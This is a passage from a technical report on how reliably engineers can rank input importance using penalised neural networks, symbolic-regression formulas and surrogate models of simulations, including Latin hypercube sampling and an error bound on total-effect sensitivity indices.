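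The built-in ranking did worse when Phan and colleagues treated the signature as a continuous quantity, which is closer to predicting strength. In four of ten models, a property called the torsion degree ranked second. Keeping only the top two inputs in those models gave an accuracy of 54.9%, no better than the 55.7% from the top input alone. The penalties also cost accuracy here, lowering it from 91.5% to 85.5%. (A plain additive model reached only 65.0%, and an ordinary network 94.7%.)

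Phan and colleagues also tried to rank the inputs by the weights of an ordinary network in the original classification task. They added a penalty that pushes all of an input's first-layer weights towards zero together. The top input was the same as before, but the network's accuracy with only its top three inputs was 50.2%, against 78.1% for the projected model. They attribute this to the later layers, which can freely recombine the first layer's outputs. A much stronger penalty improved the choice of inputs, but lowered the accuracy with all 17 inputs from about 96% to 87%.

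These results favour the projected model over the weights of an ordinary network, at least for this task. But most engineering tables have about a thousand noisy rows, and the paper's engineering example doesn't test the ranking. It uses 96 snapshots from one simulated fracture, with three inputs.

### Formulas found by search

Symbolic regression searches for an explicit formula that fits the data. A common method, genetic programming, starts with many random formulas, keeps the accurate and short ones, and repeatedly changes and recombines them. Engineers often prefer the resulting formula to a network because they can read it, check its units and use it in a spreadsheet. Palar, Saves and colleagues (2026) note in their survey, *Interpretable and Explainable Surrogate Modeling for Simulations*, that such formulas are useful for quick estimates in early design and inspire trust because people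 can see them.

A readable formula still doesn't fix a ranking. One formula for the knot signature, which mathematicians wrote by hand, is

$$\frac{\lambda a}{2(a^2+b^2)}$$

where $\lambda$ is the longitudinal translation, and $a$ and $b$ are the real and imaginary parts of the meridional translation. Its slopes with respect to $\lambda$ and $a$ are

$$\frac{a}{2(a^2+b^2)}\qquad\text{and}\qquad\frac{\lambda(b^2-a^2)}{2(a^2+b^2)^2}$$

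A small change in $\lambda$ has no effect when $a=0$, and a small change in $a$ has no effect when $a=b$. Whether $\lambda$ or $a$ matters more depends on the knot, just as the ranking of cement and age depended on the mix in the made-up network at the start of the report.

The search can also find different formulas that are about equally accurate. In the test by Phan and colleagues, a formula in $\lambda$, $a$ and $b$ was 79.3% accurate, and one that used the cusp volume instead of $b$ was 81.2% accurate. An engineer who saw only the second formula might conclude that $b$ is irrelevant. That formula also contains 52 constants, so it isn't easy to understand even though it is written out in full.

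Palar and colleagues recommend calculating formal sensitivity measures even for interpretable models. This is easier when the model is a formula, because the engineer can work out its slopes, and often its variance shares, exactly. The engineer still has to choose the measure and the ranges of the inputs.

### A network that stands in for a simulator

The most favourable case for ranking inputs is a network that approximates a computer simulation. A detailed simulation of a bridge or a wing can take hours per run, so an engineer runs it perhaps a few hundred times and fits a network to the results. The engineer then uses this network, called a surrogate model, to make the thousands of predictions that a sensitivity analysis needs.

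The engineer also chooses the inputs of every run. A common method is Latin hypercube sampling. For 100 runs, it divides the range of each input into 100 equal intervals, uses each interval once, and combines the values at random. The runs then cover the whole range of each input, and correlations between inputs are small, typically around 0.1 for 100 runs. Improved versions reduce these correlations further.

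This removes several of the problems with compiled data:

- No input can stand in for another, so a network can't ignore one of them without losing accuracy.
- Shuffling an input creates combinations inside the region that the runs cover, so the network doesn't have to extrapolate far.
- The engineer sets the inputs directly, so no hidden common cause can link an input to the output. An input's effect in the simulation is a causal effect in that simulation.
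- If a prediction looks suspicious, the engineer can run the simulation at that point and compare.

When the inputs are independent, the output variance can also be divided cleanly, so a ranking by total-effect index has a definite meaning. Palar and colleagues recommend using this ranking to decide which design variables deserve attention and which can be held constant. The ranking still applies only to the chosen input ranges, and another measure could give a different order.

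Palar and colleagues point out that correlated inputs are generally not an issue when engineers use simulations to explore designs, but can occur in studies of uncertainty or reliability, where the inputs represent real loads or material properties that vary together. Mix proportions also need care, because amounts chosen independently for each ingredient won't add up to a cubic metre. One solution is to vary quantities such as the water-binder ratio, the share of slag in the binder and the paste volume, and calculate the amounts from those.

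### What approximation error does to the ranking

The ranking describes the surrogate, and Palar and colleagues stress that it applies to the simulation only where the surrogate is accurate. For independent inputs, the possible damage has a simple limit. Let $S_{Tj}$ be the total-effect index of input $j$ in the simulation and $\hat S_{Tj}$ the index in the surrogate, both as shares of the simulation's variance. If $R^2$ is the surrogate's accuracy over the same input distribution, then

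$$\left|\sqrt{\hat S_{Tj}}-\sqrt{S_{Tj}}\right|\le\sqrt{1-R^2}$$

The limit holds because the square root of the unscaled index behaves like a length, so adding an error to the function changes that square root by at most the length of the error.

With an $R^2$ of 0.99, the square root of an index computed from the surrogate can be wrong by up to 0.1. If the surrogate gives an index of 0.50, the true index is between 0.37 and 0.65, and if it gives 0.04, the true index is between 0.01 and 0.09. An input with a surrogate index of 0.50 must therefore truly rank above one at 0.25, but not necessarily above one at 0.30.

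This is how the surrogate for the flood model could explain 99% of the variance in cost and still swap two inputs whose true indices were 25.3% and 22.9%. It would need an $R^2$ of about 0.99985 to guarantee their order. These are worst cases, and real errors usually affect the indices less, but a high $R^2$ supports the large differences in a ranking much better than the small ones.

Palar and colleagues distinguish two sources of uncertainty in importance scores. The first is the finite sample used to calculate the score, which an engineer can easily enlarge because the surrogate is fast. The second is the limited number of simulation runs used to fit the surrogate, which they consider more critical because only more data can reduce it. They suggest refitting the surrogate to resampled runs to see how much the scores change. The engineer can also add runs where the surrogate is most uncertain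 and check whether the ranking changes.

An engineer can settle a close ranking between two inputs by running the simulation itself instead of the surrogate. The engineer takes 100 random runs, repeats each one with a new random value for one input only, and averages the squared changes in the output. Half of this average, divided by the output variance, estimates that input's total-effect index. Doing this for two inputs takes 300 runs, including the original 100. If the two estimates are still too close to separate, the difference is probably too small to affect the design.

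A compiled table of old concrete tests does not allow this, because nobody can go back and cast the same specimen with one ingredient changed. Even for a simulation, the check does not cover physics that the simulation leaves out. If a model of a concrete beam ignores shrinkage, an input that acts only through shrinkage will have an index of zero, however many runs the engineer adds.
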